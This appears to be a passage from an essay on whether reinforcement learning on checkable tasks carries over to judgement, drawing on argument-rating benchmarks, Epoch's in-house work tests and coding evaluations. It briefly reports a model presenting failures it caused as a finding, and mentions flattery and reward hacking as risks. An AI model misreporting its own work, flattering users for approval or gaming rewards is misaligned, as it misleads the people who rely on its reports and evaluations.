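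*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes, for example, an attempt to derive an "ought" purely from facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05.

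A better critique addresses the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is already a moral claim. The experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 overrated the weak critique, giving it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness.

A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, as Epoch AI explains. Experts don't agree perfectly, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. They combine LMCA with a test of logical consistency and a test of decision theory to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The estimated ceiling of the index is therefore:

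0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on LMCA, 73.6 plus or minus 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate in about a year, and Todd extrapolated that models would match human experts on it in the first half of 2028.

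Models are getting better at predicting these ratings. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a higher score partly means closer agreement with one person. To test how much the ratings depend on the rater, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments and then discussed them for seven to eight hours in total. On the arguments with more than one rater, people agreed with each other more than models agreed with people.

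Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model could also predict ratings well just by recognising the writing style, without following the arguments, because long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong and model-written ones are disproportionately weak.

An experiment in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* partly addresses this concern. Before training, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored 29% of very weak model-written critiques at 0.9 or higher, but only 10% of equally weak human-written ones. After training on expert ratings, it scored no very weak critique that high. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't simply memorised their wording.

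### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

Even if models are getting better at judging arguments, training on mathematics and code may not be the reason. Newer models also differ in their pre-training, and many developers use human preferences and rubric scores as rewards. Todd's examples all involve released models, so they don't show which kind of training caused any improvement.

A controlled study would train one of two identical copies of a model on mathematics and code with verifiable rewards, then compare both copies on open-ended work. The closest experiments described earlier had mixed results. Training on outcome-rewarded puzzle games slightly improved general reasoning in Yuan and colleagues' model, but training on the mathematics version of Wang and colleagues' spy game made a model write worse stories. Both experiments used models with about 4 billion parameters, and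 neither isolates the effect of ordinary RLVR on open-ended work.

Written reasoning offers an indirect test, because RLVR trains models to reason before they answer. If that skill carries over, reasoning should help a model judge arguments. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues found that it typically didn't. One of their measures looks at pairs of critiques of the same text. When a model ranks a pair in the wrong order, its error is the difference between the expert's two ratings, and the final score averages over all pairs. For example, if the expert ratings are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model swaps the top two, the error is:

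(0.4 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.13

In the more recent experiment, written reasoning reduced this error from 0.065 to 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.108 to 0.100 for the untrained Qwen model. This could mean that reasoning skills now transfer better than they did in 2025. However, the evaluation was small and covered only two models, and the researchers could only approximate Opus 4.8's score without reasoning.

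Dwarkesh Patel describes the AI companies' plan as a bet that training on millions of verifiable tasks, in thousands of environments, will produce general problem-solving skills. To show how much the plan requires, Patel asks whether a model trained this way could have given Lyndon Johnson advice better than his own judgement in the 1948 Texas Senate race, or could have built SpaceX from $100 million in 2002. Patel calls this an open empirical question.

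Patel cites a hint that transfer is limited: a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short texts may do worse on long ones. If models don't transfer well from short tasks to long ones, Patel doubts that training on office tasks will prepare them to build a business. Patel admits this may read too much into the remark, which was about length of text rather than kinds of work. Developers can also train on longer tasks directly, as the search specialist in K2-Horizon shows.

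Patel objects more to the current training method than to AI's prospects. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that if models were close to learning as people do, training them on verifiable outcomes would be "doomed". A new employee can learn a spreadsheet program on the job, whereas AI companies pay for special environments to teach models to use one.

Patel thinks models might also learn from their work by the end of 2027. In one proposed method, a model learns how to do a job over a long session. Developers then train the original model, which hasn't seen the session, to make the same predictions as the model that has. This requires no verifiable reward for the task, but the model must have learned the right lessons during the session. Patel suggests that users could help judge whether it did by giving a week's work a thumbs up or down. That rating would be an outcome reward,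 and a model could learn to get approval by flattering the user.

Todd also expects more efficient learning methods to speed up progress. Todd argues that finding them is probably a verifiable task, and that AI could therefore find them in as little as a year. Todd and Patel therefore disagree more about how far current methods will take AI than about whether it can eventually learn judgement.

Developers may also be able to train on expert judgement directly. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a longer training run on 262 rated critiques cut Qwen's ranking error from 0.111 to 0.053 on critiques it hadn't seen. The researchers suggest using such judges to train models to produce better arguments, but expect reward hacking to be a major challenge.

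### Work graded by hand

Judging a finished argument is only a small part of most jobs. Epoch AI therefore tests models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric's requirements. Epoch would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for revision.

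The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A simple program could have counted the missing answers, but recognising that the length limit had caused them took judgement.

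*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in November met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any training method that uses models as judges.

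The 17-point gap suggests that the benchmarks in the index don't measure something that matters in Epoch's work. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score also rose by 17 points from one version of Fable to the next, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. Fable's rise is hard to reconcile with a ceiling just above the October scores, but one improvement by one company doesn't establish a trend.

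METR has also found that agents have much worse judgement and reliability than human experts, but do exceptionally well on problems where they can easily check their progress. Easy checking may not be the only cause. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR’s time horizon* quotes METR's suggestion that agents do well on the coding benchmark MirrorCode because its tasks have precise, checkable specifications, because AI companies already train on similar tasks, or both.

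Coding is a useful test case because models have had a great deal of practice at it and researchers can compare easy checks with hard ones. METR found that maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, would not accept many of the changes that pass SWE-bench's tests, as *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* notes. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

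The remaining failures are unlikely to come from a lack of coding practice. Some may occur because automated tests rarely reward qualities that maintainers care about, such as how easy the code is to change later. But FrontierCode's tasks may also be harder in other ways, and whether models are improving more slowly on this measure than on ordinary tests can't be judged from a single score.

### Measuring what is hard to check

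To measure progress at a hard-to-check skill, researchers usually have to pick a part of it that people or programs can grade, and that part may improve faster than the rest. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* similarly criticizes benchmarks in general, saying "they only measure things that are easy to measure".

| Skill | What the test measures | What the test leaves out |
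|---|---|---|
| Conceptual reasoning | How closely ratings of arguments match the experts' | Finding new arguments and reaching a conclusion |
| Research taste | How little computing power a model's experiments need to reach a set goal | Choosing a goal worth pursuing |
| Creative writing | Which of two texts readers prefer | Whether a long book holds together |
| Good software design | Whether a maintainer would merge a change | How well the design works years later |
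| Research at Epoch | How much of a rubric for employees the work meets | Whether the findings turn out to matter |

The research-taste benchmark is one of Todd's examples. A model has to improve a given result, for instance by adapting another model to a particular task, and choosing better experiments lets it get the same result with less computing power. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026. Choosing experiments well is a valuable part of research taste, but a scientist with good taste also notices when the assigned goal isn't worth pursuing, and the benchmark can't reward that.

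Tests can also understate progress. In the 14-requirement task from *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, some attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 were nearly right but left out a minus sign, so two AI players cooperated when they should have competed. Under pass-or-fail grading, these attempts get the same mark as one from GPT-3 that barely started. Researchers who reject every model's ideas as unusable could similarly miss that the ideas are getting better.

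Replacing tasks that models have mastered also hides progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from Epoch's test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If a model scores 100% on one of a test's five tasks and averages 65% on the other four, its overall average is 72%. Removing the mastered task lowers that average to 65%, even though the model is no worse.

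The measuring problem can make the sceptics' claim impossible to disprove if, whenever models improve on a test, sceptics conclude that it measured only the checkable part of judgement. To avoid this, they would need to say in advance which test they would accept. For the shop, a panel of experienced shopkeepers could compare business plans by people and by several generations of models, without knowing who wrote which. Grading old and new plans together would prevent a change in the panel's standards over the years from being mistaken for progress, and the plans would still call for choices that no program can mark.
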